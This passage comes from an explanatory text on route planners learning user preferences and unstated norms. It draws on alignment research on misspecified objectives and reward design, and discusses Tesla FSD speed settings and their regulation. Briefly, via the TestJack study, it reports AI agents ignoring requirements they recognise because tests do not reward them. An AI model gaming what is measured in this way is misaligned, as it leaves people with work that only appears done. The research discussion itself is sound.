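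Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that a driver may be lost or following someone's directions, but expect such errors to cancel out over many trips. Wrong turns plausibly do, since they can lead anywhere, but errors from habit or not knowing other routes don't, because the driver takes the same road every day.

The app's own suggestions can distort the data in the same way. Suppose 100 drivers all have a w of 1.5 and the app suggests A. Seventy take A without looking at the other routes, and thirty compare the routes and take C. A program that treats all these trips as free choices estimates that most drivers have a w below 1.25. The app then suggests A again the next month and collects similar data.

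Google's training trips came from people using navigation, many of whom probably saw a suggested route. A driver who followed the old planner's suggestion would count as a correct prediction for that planner. This may have made the old planner look better than it was and the reported gain too small. Training on such trips would also have taught the new model to imitate the old one. The paper states that RHIP will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users really want, even after careful filtering of the trips.

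Choices between displayed routes are better evidence. Waze records the routes a driver did not select, and the Adaptive Route Advisor showed people specific routes to compare, so a developer can at least assume the alternatives were on the screen. People may still pick whichever route is at the top. An app could measure this by occasionally swapping the order of two routes it rates equally good. If drivers mostly take the top one either way, their selections are weak evidence of their weights.

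### The privacy cost

Learning from trips requires a record of where someone has been, which can reveal where they live and work, when they are away from home, and whether they have visited a clinic or a place of worship. Their answers to a few questions about A and C don't reveal any of this.

Privacy also makes the results hard to check. Google did not publish its data because of its privacy obligations to users, so outsiders cannot retrain the model or test how much the app's suggestions influenced it.

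Delling and colleagues propose learning the weights inside the car or on the user's own computer, so that the trips never leave the user's control. On a workstation with powerful graphics processors, their program took less than 30 seconds for almost every driver. In their artificial tests, recording a position only every 100 seconds worked almost as well as recording one every second. Recording less often reduces the amount of data, but it still keeps the most sensitive part, the start and end of each trip.

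A device could delete the trips after learning from them and keep only a range for w, but it could not then recalculate the range if someone corrected the risk data. For example, if the map had wrongly listed A's risk as 5 points instead of 10, the device would have inferred from the choice of C that w was at least 3.33 instead of 1.25, and it would no longer have the trip it needed to fix the error.

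An app could also collect fewer trips and ask about the ones it can't explain. After a trip on B, the app could ask the driver whether they stopped on the way. If they did, the trip is not evidence about w. If not, the app could show A and C with their times and risks and ask whether the driver would have preferred either.

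## Why do routing systems miss norms that people never state?

A driver asks a route planner for the fastest way to the airport. The driver doesn't say that the route shouldn't cut across a petrol station forecourt, use an unlit track at night or frighten the passengers. A taxi driver would take all this for granted. A planner takes such norms into account only if someone has built them into the map or the cost function, and nobody can list them all in advance. Programs can infer some missing norms from other evidence, but they may also infer norms that the user rejects.

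### Why an omitted attribute has a weight of zero

Suppose there are four ways to the airport, all of them legal:

| Route | Minutes | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clifftop road | 26 | frightens the passengers |
| Farm track | 27 | has no lights at night |
| Forecourt | 29 | cuts through a petrol station to avoid a red light |
| Main road | 31 | none |

A planner that minimises only travel time will choose a clifftop road if it is the fastest route. It would make the same choice if its cost function also included fear, darkness and cutting across forecourts, each with a weight of zero. Leaving these factors out therefore has the same effect as assuming the user doesn't care about them, even if the designer simply forgot them.

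If passengers complain and the operator bans the clifftop road, the planner switches to the farm track. If the operator bans that too, the planner switches to the forecourt. The driver gets the main road only after three corrections, and on another trip the fastest route may break a norm that nobody has complained about yet.

Better optimisation makes this more likely. Suppose 2% of all possible routes break an unstated norm, and each of these is faster than any acceptable route. A program that compares five randomly chosen routes has about a 10% chance of including such a route and recommending it. With 100 routes, the chance is 87%. Dijkstra's algorithm in effect compares every route, so it always finds the shortcut if there is one. (Norms that rule out only slow routes cause no trouble, because the planner wouldn't choose those routes anyway.)

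Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes, but the machine's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute leaves less for the others. If the machine's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal.

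They point out that this final state isn't necessarily bad, but it is if gains elsewhere cannot make up for an unlimited loss on one attribute and the omitted attribute can fall far enough. In their example, a recommender system can produce advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and community well-being, but the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even balance gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement would raise these to about 7.1 each, and if the other two fell to zero, the total would be 14.1.

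A route planner can do less damage on a single trip because it chooses among existing roads and can't change them. It may still send the driver down the dark farm track.

### What people do and what they approve of

Learning weights from people's trips could fill some of the gaps, since most drivers already follow most norms. But trips show what people commonly do, which can differ from what they approve of. Suppose most drivers do 60 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. Many of them may still think speeding is wrong, especially when other people do it outside their children's school, but their GPS data won't show that.

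Speeding can affect a planner's routes even if the planner doesn't learn preferences. The model in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* uses travel times estimated from past traffic, as well as attributes such as distance, surface and speed limit. Suppose a five-kilometre road has a limit of 50 km/h but traffic usually drives at 60, so the estimated time is 5 minutes instead of 6. Another road takes 5.5 minutes, and speed cameras keep everyone on it to the limit. A planner that relies on past speeds chooses the first road, although a driver who obeys the limit would arrive half a minute earlier by the second. The operator could calculate times as if nobody exceeded the limit, but the predicted arrival times would then be wrong for most drivers.

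Trips do contain some evidence of what drivers approve of. If a thousand drivers wait at the red light when cutting through the forecourt would save two minutes, they probably have a reason. However, they may not know about the shortcut, or they may fear a fine rather than think cutting through is wrong. And if one driver in ten does cut through, a model trained on these trips learns that the shortcut is fairly unpopular, but not that the other nine would be angry to see someone use it.

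### Why incomplete contracts work better than incomplete cost functions

People often give each other incomplete instructions, usually without disaster. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains this by comparing a machine's reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what to do in every situation, but economists and lawyers have long recognised that such contracts are usually impossible to write. People can't imagine every situation, writing more terms takes time and money, and a court can't verify everything that matters. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars doesn't cover a hurricane destroying the crop or the peas arriving rotten.

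Such contracts still work because courts and shared norms fill the gaps. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't cover vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call these unwritten obligations implied terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase, because its reward function has no implied terms.

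Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They consider writing a community's norms into a machine as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they want machines to predict which actions the community would condemn and give those actions a lower reward. They regard this as separate from learning preferences, because a norm comes from how members of a group respond to each other and not from any one person's wishes.

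The comparison with contracts only partly fits a route planner. If the planner only gives directions, a human driver can fill some of the gaps, for instance by ignoring the instruction to turn into the forecourt. But the driver has to notice the problem in time, and the farm track may look like an ordinary turning until the car is a kilometre down it. Passengers in a self-driving car have no driver to correct the route.

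Mapmakers also fill some gaps. If they haven't drawn a way across the forecourt, the planner can't choose that route, whatever the driver's weights. Mapmakers' decisions resemble a court's, except that they apply to every driver in advance. They can also be wrong, as the gate in Nottingham showed.

The planner can't feel shame or lose its job, but its operator can lose customers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest giving machines information about such wider consequences. For example, an operator could record where drivers complain or leave the suggested route. If many turn back at the start of the farm track, the planner could add a penalty there without anyone explaining why.

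They also draw a lesson from economics about tasks that are hard to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, the teachers may neglect everything the tests leave out, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if the reward for cooperating with other drivers is unreliable. In a route planner, reducing the weight on time has no effect if time is the only factor, because a 26-minute route still ranks ahead of a 31-minute one. But the planner could consider every route that takes up to 20% longer than the fastest and choose the one most drivers use. On the trip to the airport, that would probably be the main road.

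### Treating the stated weights as evidence

A designer usually chooses weights with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the stated weights as evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, and not as a definition of what the designer wants everywhere. They assume that

P(stated weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × V).

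V is how good the machine's behaviour is, judged by the true weights, when it follows the stated weights in the situations the designer considered. β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. To turn the symbol ∝ ("is proportional to") into a probability, the program divides by the sum of the same expression over all the weights the designer could have stated. Bayes' rule then gives

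P(true weights | stated weights) ∝ P(stated weights | true weights) × P(true weights).

Suppose a designer tests a planner on one trip, which takes 15 minutes on tarmac or 10 minutes on gravel. A minute on tarmac costs 1, and the designer can set the cost of a minute on gravel to 1 or 2. The designer chooses 2, so the planner takes the tarmac route. The designer has never thought about fords, where a road runs through a stream, and the software counts a minute in a ford as 1 by default. With β = 0.2, the program reasons as follows:

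1. If the true weight on gravel is 2, the tarmac route costs 15 and the gravel route 20, so the designer chose well. The probability of stating 2 is exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−4)), or 73%.
2. If the true weight is 1, the gravel route costs only 10, and stating 2 was a mistake. The probability of this is 27%.
3. If both true weights were equally likely beforehand, the true weight on gravel is 2 with a probability of 73%.
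4. Neither route crosses a ford, so V is the same for every true weight on fords. The test provides no information about that weight, and the program has to keep the probabilities it started with.

Suppose the routing system started by treating weights of 1, 2 and 6 on fords as equally likely. On a new trip, one route has 17 minutes of tarmac and 3 minutes in a ford, and the other has 27 minutes of tarmac.

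| Weight on fords | Cost of the ford route | Cost of the tarmac route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weight (1) | 20 | 27 | ford |
| Average weight (3) | 26 | 27 | ford |
| Worst case (6) | 35 | 27 | tarmac |

Using the average ignores how uncertain the weight is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case among the plausible weights.

One test of the method used a simulated grid, where a robot should reach a target while staying off the grass. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. When the robot could identify each type of terrain, the method reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the stated weights literally might drive through it. In a harder version, the robot received 50 measurements for each cell instead of a label. The method still helped, but both robots did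 worse when a program first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target, while the new method was less able to identify which weights were uncertain.

The same problem would arise on a road map that lists both the farm track and a pleasant country lane as "unpaved road". If the designer tested the planner on country lanes, the program would assign high confidence to its weight for unpaved roads and apply that weight to the track. The program can be cautious about a new kind of road only if it can distinguish that road from the ones the designer considered.

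A planner that plans for the worst case also misses good surprises. If it had never encountered a car ferry, it would avoid ferries just as it avoids fords. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be necessary to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the method assumes the designer implicitly knows the true reward function. This assumption is plausible for fords, but less so for the customs of a town the designer has never visited.

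### Inferring norms from the state of the world

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, look for evidence of unstated preferences in people's surroundings. People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so things they have left intact may be things they care about. In the paper's main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a door but forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is unbroken even though Alice has been walking around the room, so the robot infers that she has been avoiding it.

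The program considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the current state s₀, and calculates how likely each would be if Alice had the weights θ:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(sequence | θ), summed over all sequences that end in s₀.

It then chooses the θ that makes the current state most likely. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives an example that is closer to routing. A robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet shows no sign of wear. Suppose people who didn't mind walking on the carpet would cross it half the time. The chance that twenty such people would all leave it untouched is about one in a million, so people probably avoid it on purpose.

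Shah and colleagues compared their program with simpler ones in small simulated rooms. One of these, which penalised every change to the room, broke a toy train to stop its movement from changing the scene. Their program left the train alone and learned to pick apples after seeing some in a basket, though nobody had told it to.

The program failed when the vase was in a part of the room that Alice had no reason to enter. The vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot drove over it. The program avoided this vase when it wasn't given Alice's starting point, because some of her possible routes would have passed the vase.

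For a route planner, a lack of tyre marks on a grass verge beside a busy road would be good evidence that people don't drive there, but a lack of marks on a remote track would not, because hardly anyone would use it anyway. Like trip data, wear shows where people go, but not whether they think they should. A path worn across a lawn shows that many people walk there, even if most of them think they shouldn't. Wear also doesn't show whether people found a drive frightening.

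*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) presents a later version of the method, which works backwards from the observed state to guess what people did. It performed fairly well with simulated robots, but the paper acknowledges that the state of the world can't completely replace stated rewards. Combining inferred preferences with a request can also be difficult, because the inferred preferences tend to favour leaving things as they are, while a request usually asks for a change. Shah and colleagues add the two together, with a factor that sets the weight on the request, but suggest that a robot could instead tell the user about a conflict and ask what to do.

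### When it is worth asking

Asking avoids a wrong guess but interrupts the user. Suppose the planner must choose between the farm track and the main road, which takes four minutes longer. It estimates a 90% chance that the driver doesn't mind the track. A driver who does mind would consider taking it as bad as arriving 20 minutes later than by the main road.

If the planner takes the track without asking, the expected gain is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 minutes. If it asks, the driver gets the better route either way, and the expected gain is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 minutes, but the driver is interrupted. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the interruption bothers the driver less than losing two minutes would. If the planner estimated a 99% chance that the driver didn't mind the track, asking would add only 12 seconds to the expected gain.

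A trip can raise many such questions, so the planner should store the answers and ask each question only once. But it can ask only about differences it can recognise, and the operator has to rely on complaints to learn about the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a machine with an incomplete goal can still be useful if people keep changing the goal as they see the results. In routing, however, someone has to experience a bad route before the operator can correct it.

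### Do language models supply the missing norms?

Language models might supply some of the shared culture that a cost function lacks, because their training text includes a lot about bad manners, dark roads and nervous passengers. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of unstated requirements, contains 1,225 requests for trips of three to seven days. It checks each plan against up to five requirements from the request, such as the budget, and eight "commonsense" constraints that the request doesn't mention. One of these forbids combining a flight with driving one's own car, much like the rule in Liu and colleagues' planner about a car left at home. Others forbid visiting the same restaurant or attraction twice.

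In early 2024, GPT-4 met all the constraints in only 0.6% of cases, and the other models in none. These results don't show how well current models perform. The test was also severe because a plan had to meet every constraint to pass. If a plan had a 90% chance of meeting each of 13 constraints independently, it would meet all of them only 25% of the time. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) still uses this all-or-nothing score.

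The score also doesn't isolate unstated norms, because a plan can fail by exceeding the budget. Even the "commonsense" part is open to dispute, since some travellers would happily eat at the same restaurant twice. *ATLAS* (2025) describes these constraints as implicit, practical logic. But *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* (2024) reports that the evaluation includes "odd rules", and it gives its agents specific guidance about them. The score of an agent given such guidance doesn't show whether it could have supplied the rules itself.

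*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests unstated requirements more directly, in 205 simulated iPhone tasks. In one task, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The model should also switch the sound to mono and centre the balance, so that both people hear everything. In another, the user wants to forward an email thread to a new supplier, and the model should first remove internal comments about prices.

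The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks, although it met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average. Newer versions weren't always better. GPT-5 completed 44.9% of the tasks, GPT-5.1 only 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Giving models more time to think made little difference. The models often failed because they didn't look for available information, such as a conflicting appointment in the calendar.

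These figures probably understate how well models handle everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. Companies have also released newer models since then. The models could not ask the user questions, because the test represents background tasks in which interruptions are unwelcome. An assistant that could ask about the email thread might do much better.

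A model's general ability may not reliably indicate how well it responds to unstated needs. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models act on needs that users imply but don't state. The models had difficulty offering something useful for the user's next step after finishing a task, and their results on six standard tests poorly predicted how well they did this.

A model may also recognise an unstated requirement and ignore it. *TestJack* (2026), a study of tests for programming agents, gives two possible reasons. Agents get no credit for behaviour the tests don't check, and their instructions often tell them to change as little as possible. An untested requirement is like an attribute with a weight of zero. A language model trained to suggest routes and rewarded only for short travel times might recommend the farm track even though it could explain why most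 people would avoid it.

### Norms that vary, and wrong guesses

The right norm also depends on the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nobody would care about the vase if the boxes contained medical equipment for injured people, unless the vase was sacred to them. Similarly, a driver taking someone to hospital may want the farm track, and a passenger who dislikes the clifftop road may love it on holiday.

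Norms also differ between places. The regional parts of Google's model can learn that drivers in one region avoid something that drivers in another accept. But the model is still learning habits, and a region can contain communities that disagree. It is also unclear whose norms should apply to a visitor. Local norms seem more relevant to the forecourt, because its owner and customers have to put up with the cars, while the visitor's own feelings seem more relevant to the unlit track.

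Some methods encourage a program to guess what users haven't said. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (2025) prompts a language model to play five experts, including a sociologist and a psychologist, and propose an unstated need in each role. It then prompts the model for deeper preferences that the user hasn't mentioned. This may reveal something useful, but the prompts call for a preference even when the user has none, so another step has to reject the bad guesses.

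Guesses based on groups are especially risky. In the survey by Hendawi and colleagues, women on average favoured the safest route at night. A program that applied this preference to every woman would give longer routes to those who wanted the fastest one. An extra four minutes each way on a daily commute would add up to about 33 hours over 250 working days.

Users can also overlook a wrongly assumed norm more easily than a missing one. A driver sent down the unlit track knows something has gone wrong and can complain, but one who would have liked the track and never sees it has no reason to suspect that the program excluded it. The app should therefore list the norms it has assumed, with the minutes each one adds, and let the driver switch off those that affect only the people in the car. The forecourt norm is different, because switching it off would save the driver two minutes but make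 things worse for people who have no say in the route.

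## May a user trade away the law or other people's safety?

Most people accept that an adult may take risks with their own life, but a user has a much weaker claim to take risks with a stranger's. A driver who switches off the forecourt norm inconveniences other people to save two minutes, and one who sets a car to speed past a school puts people in danger. Regulators disagree about settings that allow speeding. In late 2026, American drivers can choose a Tesla profile that exceeds the speed limit, while the version approved in the Netherlands may exceed it by at most 10%.

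### Own risk and imposed risk

A route can be safer for the driver and more dangerous for everyone else. Here is an invented example, with risk in points of expected serious injury:

| Route | Minutes | Risk to the driver | Risk to others | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Residential streets | 20 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

On the residential streets, low speeds and a steel car body protect the driver, but a child on a bicycle has no such protection. A planner that counts only the driver's risk chooses these streets for any driver who gives safety a weight above zero. The driver's risk falls by 3 points, and the risk to people along the route rises by 5. Crash rates don't show this transfer because they count the crashes on a road without separating the people who caused the danger from those who got hurt.

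Driving style can also shift risk onto other people. A car that passes close to a cyclist to stay well away from oncoming traffic lowers its occupants' risk and raises the cyclist's. The choice of car can do the same. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the probability of a death in the struck car by 47%.

Passengers are an intermediate case. An adult can object to the driver's settings or get out, but a small child can't.

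### Rolling stops

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates the car, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to the test version, which let the car pass a stop sign at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h).

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists seven conditions for the function. The driver had to have enabled it in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching a junction where every road has a stop sign, at less than 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction and no pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be good, and no road at the junction could have a speed limit above 30 mph. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

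Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the function on 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

This was almost purely a user-set trade-off between time and obeying the law. The conditions were meant to keep the extra risk small, and many human drivers also roll through stops. But the driver saved a few seconds, while a pedestrian the cameras missed would have borne much of the risk. A full stop is useful because the driver may have overlooked someone, so requiring one only when the software detects someone defeats part of its purpose.

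### From rolling stops to "Mad Max"

A larger recall followed in February 2023, covering 362,758 cars, because FSD could behave unsafely at junctions and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

In October 2025, Tesla introduced two new speed profiles, one at each end of the range. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual, describes five:

| Profile | Behaviour |
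|---|---|
| Sloth | drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | keeps to slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | drives faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes |

The Sloth profile is the default, but the car keeps the driver's last choice for the next trip. The release notes copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* state that more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds and that the driver remains responsible for the speed. Each profile also combines several preferences in one setting. LarrysWorld's *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a review of a slightly later version, complains that drivers can no longer set a maximum speed and that only Sloth stays within the limit. No profile combines normal lane changes with a legal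 speed.

NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max the same month and added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to The Star's *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). The driver's responsibility is a weak reason for allowing the profile, since drivers were just as responsible for the rolling stops that Tesla had to remove. Holding the driver responsible determines who is punished after a crash, but it doesn't give the injured person a say beforehand.

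### The American inquiries in late 2026

NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.88 million cars. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents in which FSD reportedly broke traffic law, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most involved driving through red lights or into opposing lanes. The agency wants to know whether the car acts so unexpectedly that an attentive driver can't intervene in time.

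These look like errors rather than preferences, because no driver selects a profile that runs red lights. In December 2025, NHTSA added railway crossings to the list of violations and asked Tesla for detailed records in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), but the request didn't mention speeding or the speed profiles. So even if this investigation ends in a recall, it may not settle whether a driver can order a car to speed.

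Ott (2026) reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla received an extension until 23 February 2026 to answer. According to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), the investigation was still at its first stage on 2 September and had not led to a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* explains that a separate, more advanced investigation of FSD concerns poor visibility.

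The newest case is a petition accusing Tesla's driverless taxis of speeding in active school zones, which NHTSA began reviewing on 9 October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the evidence consists of three videos and four incidents, none of them a crash, and that NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. The case is small, but it may matter more for user settings than its size suggests because, with nobody at the wheel, neither the company nor the regulator can say that the driver is responsible for the speed.

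### Speed assistance and speed offsets in Europe

European rules are stricter about what a driver can set in advance, but they don't prevent speeding. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has needed intelligent speed assistance, which detects the limit from signs or map data. The manufacturer can choose a warning by sound or vibration, a pedal that pushes back, or a function that holds the car to the limit. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator, or switch it off until the next time the car starts.

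The override makes sense because the system may misread a sign, and a driver may need to accelerate out of danger. The driver still has to act each time to exceed the limit, whereas a stored setting has the machine speed on the driver's behalf.

Such a setting came to Europe in April 2026, when the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved FSD. Drivers could set a "speed offset" of up to 50%, which allows 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. The driver saves 40 seconds per kilometre, but a pedestrian faces a car with 2.25 times as much kinetic energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed.

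In September 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, asked for the function to be rejected (ETSC, 2026). It cited a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. As quoted in Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, the regulation bars a system from letting the driver set a default offset above the speed limit. On 3 November, RDW approved a compromise that Germany had negotiated with Tesla. According to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), the offset is now at most 10% and returns to zero at every start, much as speed assistance switches itself back on. In the same 30 km/h zone, the car can now reach 33 km/h, which saves 11 seconds per kilometre and increases its kinetic energy by 21%.

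Not everyone accepts this. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that Sweden's transport administration wanted the ability to exceed limits removed altogether, and that France says it won't authorise the system as it stands. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee that decides on EU-wide approval postponed its meeting to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, says a vote is possible at that meeting.

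### Should the user decide?

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) is the best-known proposal for letting users decide. In it, the passenger of a self-driving car sets a knob in advance to control how the car reacts when it can no longer avoid an accident. The settings range from altruistic (others come first) through impartial to egoistic (the passengers come first), and the car calculates its reaction accordingly.

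The idea fits easily into a weighted sum. Let k be the weight on harm to the passenger and 1 − k the weight on harm to others. Suppose swerving has a 10% chance of killing the passenger, while braking in lane has a 30% chance of killing a pedestrian. The car brakes in lane if

0.3 × (1 − k) < 0.1 × k,

which is true when k is above 0.75. An impartial passenger, with a k of 0.5, would get the swerve.

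One argument for the knob is that human drivers already make this choice. In many legal systems, someone who harms a stranger to save their own life in a sudden emergency can plead necessity. A manufacturer that fixes the car's reaction makes the choice for people who might reasonably have chosen differently. With the knob, the user makes the choice and bears the moral burden of it.

But the law's leniency towards a person who swerves in panic is a poor reason to be lenient towards someone who chooses a setting in advance, with time to think. Gogoll and Müller (2017) add a practical objection in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, that selfish settings can leave everybody worse off. Suppose a selfish setting lowers the passenger's own risk by 1 point and adds 2 points in total to everyone else's. Each person gains by choosing it, whatever others do. But if everyone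 chooses it, each person avoids 1 point of risk and takes on about 2 from the others, so their risk rises by about 1 point overall.

A defender of the knob could reply that it can exclude egoistic settings and still offer altruistic ones, which are the most admirable part of the proposal. A user who would rather hit a wall than a pedestrian harms nobody else by choosing that setting, at least when travelling alone.

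### Should the law set a minimum, or the public set everything?

A second position is that the law sets a minimum and users choose freely among lawful options. This rule is familiar and easy to check, and existing software can apply it by excluding illegal options or ranking legality above everything else.

Its weakness is that lawful behaviour can still impose a lot of risk. Both routes in the table are legal, and in many places so is driving at exactly the speed limit past a crowd of children leaving school. Defenders can reply that the law should be improved, for example with a lower limit at school times. That works for dangers legislators know about, but they can't write a separate limit for every street and hour.

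Gogoll and Müller support the third position, that the public should set one policy for all cars. People would then no longer be tempted to choose more selfish settings than their neighbours, and a pedestrian's safety would no longer depend on the preferences of whoever is in the approaching car.

However, people may not buy a car that follows such a policy. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports that 76% of participants in one study thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But respondents preferred to ride in a car that protected them, and were less willing to buy one if the government required it to sacrifice passengers to save more people. If self-driving cars turn out much safer than human drivers, a policy that deters buyers could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

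That objection is much stronger against rules about sacrificing passengers, which matter only in very rare accidents, than against a rule that a car mustn't do 45 in a 30 zone. A single public policy on risks imposed on others would also leave people free to choose scenic roads, avoid tolls or take longer routes for their own safety.

### When breaking a rule is safer

Strictly obeying traffic law can be dangerous. A car that never crosses a solid line may pass a cyclist too closely, and one that never enters a junction on red may block an ambulance. Some laws already contain exceptions. In Britain, for example, a driver may cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist moving at 10 mph or less, if it is safe.

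None of these cases requires a personal weight on the law. If crossing the line lowers the risk to everyone, the car should cross it whether its user is hurried or cautious. The earlier rulebook example, which could rank clearance from an obstacle above staying in lane, handles this without a weight for how much the passenger cares about lines. Breaking rules because the user is in a hurry has a different justification, even if the resulting manoeuvre is sometimes the same.

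Speeding with the traffic is harder to judge. RDW justifies the offset by saying that exceeding the limit may be necessary for safety and traffic flow. This is plausible on a motorway, where a car much slower than the others can provoke dangerous overtaking, but much less so on an empty residential street, where the percentage set by the driver still applies.

FSD can also adapt its speed to other cars. Finland's regulator, Traficom, says it may do so when the limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate. The safety council objects that speeding drivers are no guide to the legal limit. If most cars matched each other's speed, they could also keep one another above the limit without anyone choosing to speed.

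### When everyone gets the best route

Some harms appear only when many people follow the same advice. Suppose each driver in a town commutes by one of two roads. The first always takes 60 minutes. The second takes 60 × x minutes, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 15 minutes if a quarter of them do.

A planner that finds each person's fastest route will send them all down the second road, because it never takes more than 60 minutes and takes less if even a few people stay away. Then x is 1 and everyone drives for 60 minutes. For any split, the average is

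(1 − x) × 60 + x × 60x = 60 − 60x + 60x².

The average journey time is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then take 60 minutes and half take 30, so the average is 45. The personalised planner made no mistake for any individual, yet it increased the average by a third. Roughgarden and Tardos (2002) proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* that this is the largest possible increase when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic.

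Users might fix this by putting a weight on other people's time. One more driver on the second road delays the others by 60x minutes in total. If all drivers counted those minutes like their own, they would treat the second road as taking 120x minutes and split evenly between the two roads. If only a fifth did so, that fifth would take the first road and drive for 60 minutes, while the rest would take the second and drive for 48. The average would fall to 50.4 minutes, but the considerate drivers would get none of the benefit.

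So the solution has to cover everyone. A toll worth 30 minutes on the second road would produce the even split, since 30 minutes of driving plus the toll equals the 60 minutes on the first. Alternatively, an app could have drivers take turns, so that each averages 45 minutes. Taking turns works only if most drivers use the app and follow it, because each day the half assigned to the first road could save time by switching to the second.

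This calculation leaves out the residents along the second road. *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) found that, in a model of Los Angeles, traffic on small local roads rose as more drivers used routing apps. The effect is difficult to measure directly because a traffic counter can't record why a driver chose a street.

Leonia, a New Jersey borough of about 9,000 people near the George Washington Bridge, blamed navigation apps for filling its streets with commuters. In January 2018 it closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour, with fines of $200. A state court struck down the ban later that year because the borough didn't have approval from the state's transport department. Requiring approval makes sense, because a town that closes its streets may push the traffic into the next one.

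The evidence is better for physical barriers, which London boroughs have used to stop through traffic in residential areas. Thomas and Aldred (2024), in *Changes in Motor Traffic in London's Low Traffic Neighbourhoods and Boundary Roads*, found that traffic inside the areas fell by almost half on average, with little change on the roads around them. In one borough, Waltham Forest, injuries inside the areas fell to about a third, and Laverty, Aldred and Goodman (2021) found no sign of a change on the boundary roads. These barriers stop all through traffic, whether or not an app suggested the route, so the results show the effect of removing through traffic but not how much of it apps had caused.

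### Which weights need a fixed limit

Users can safely set their own weights on scenery, tolls, comfort and time, provided that other people's safety has a separate place in the formula:

cost = time + w × own risk + v × risk to others.

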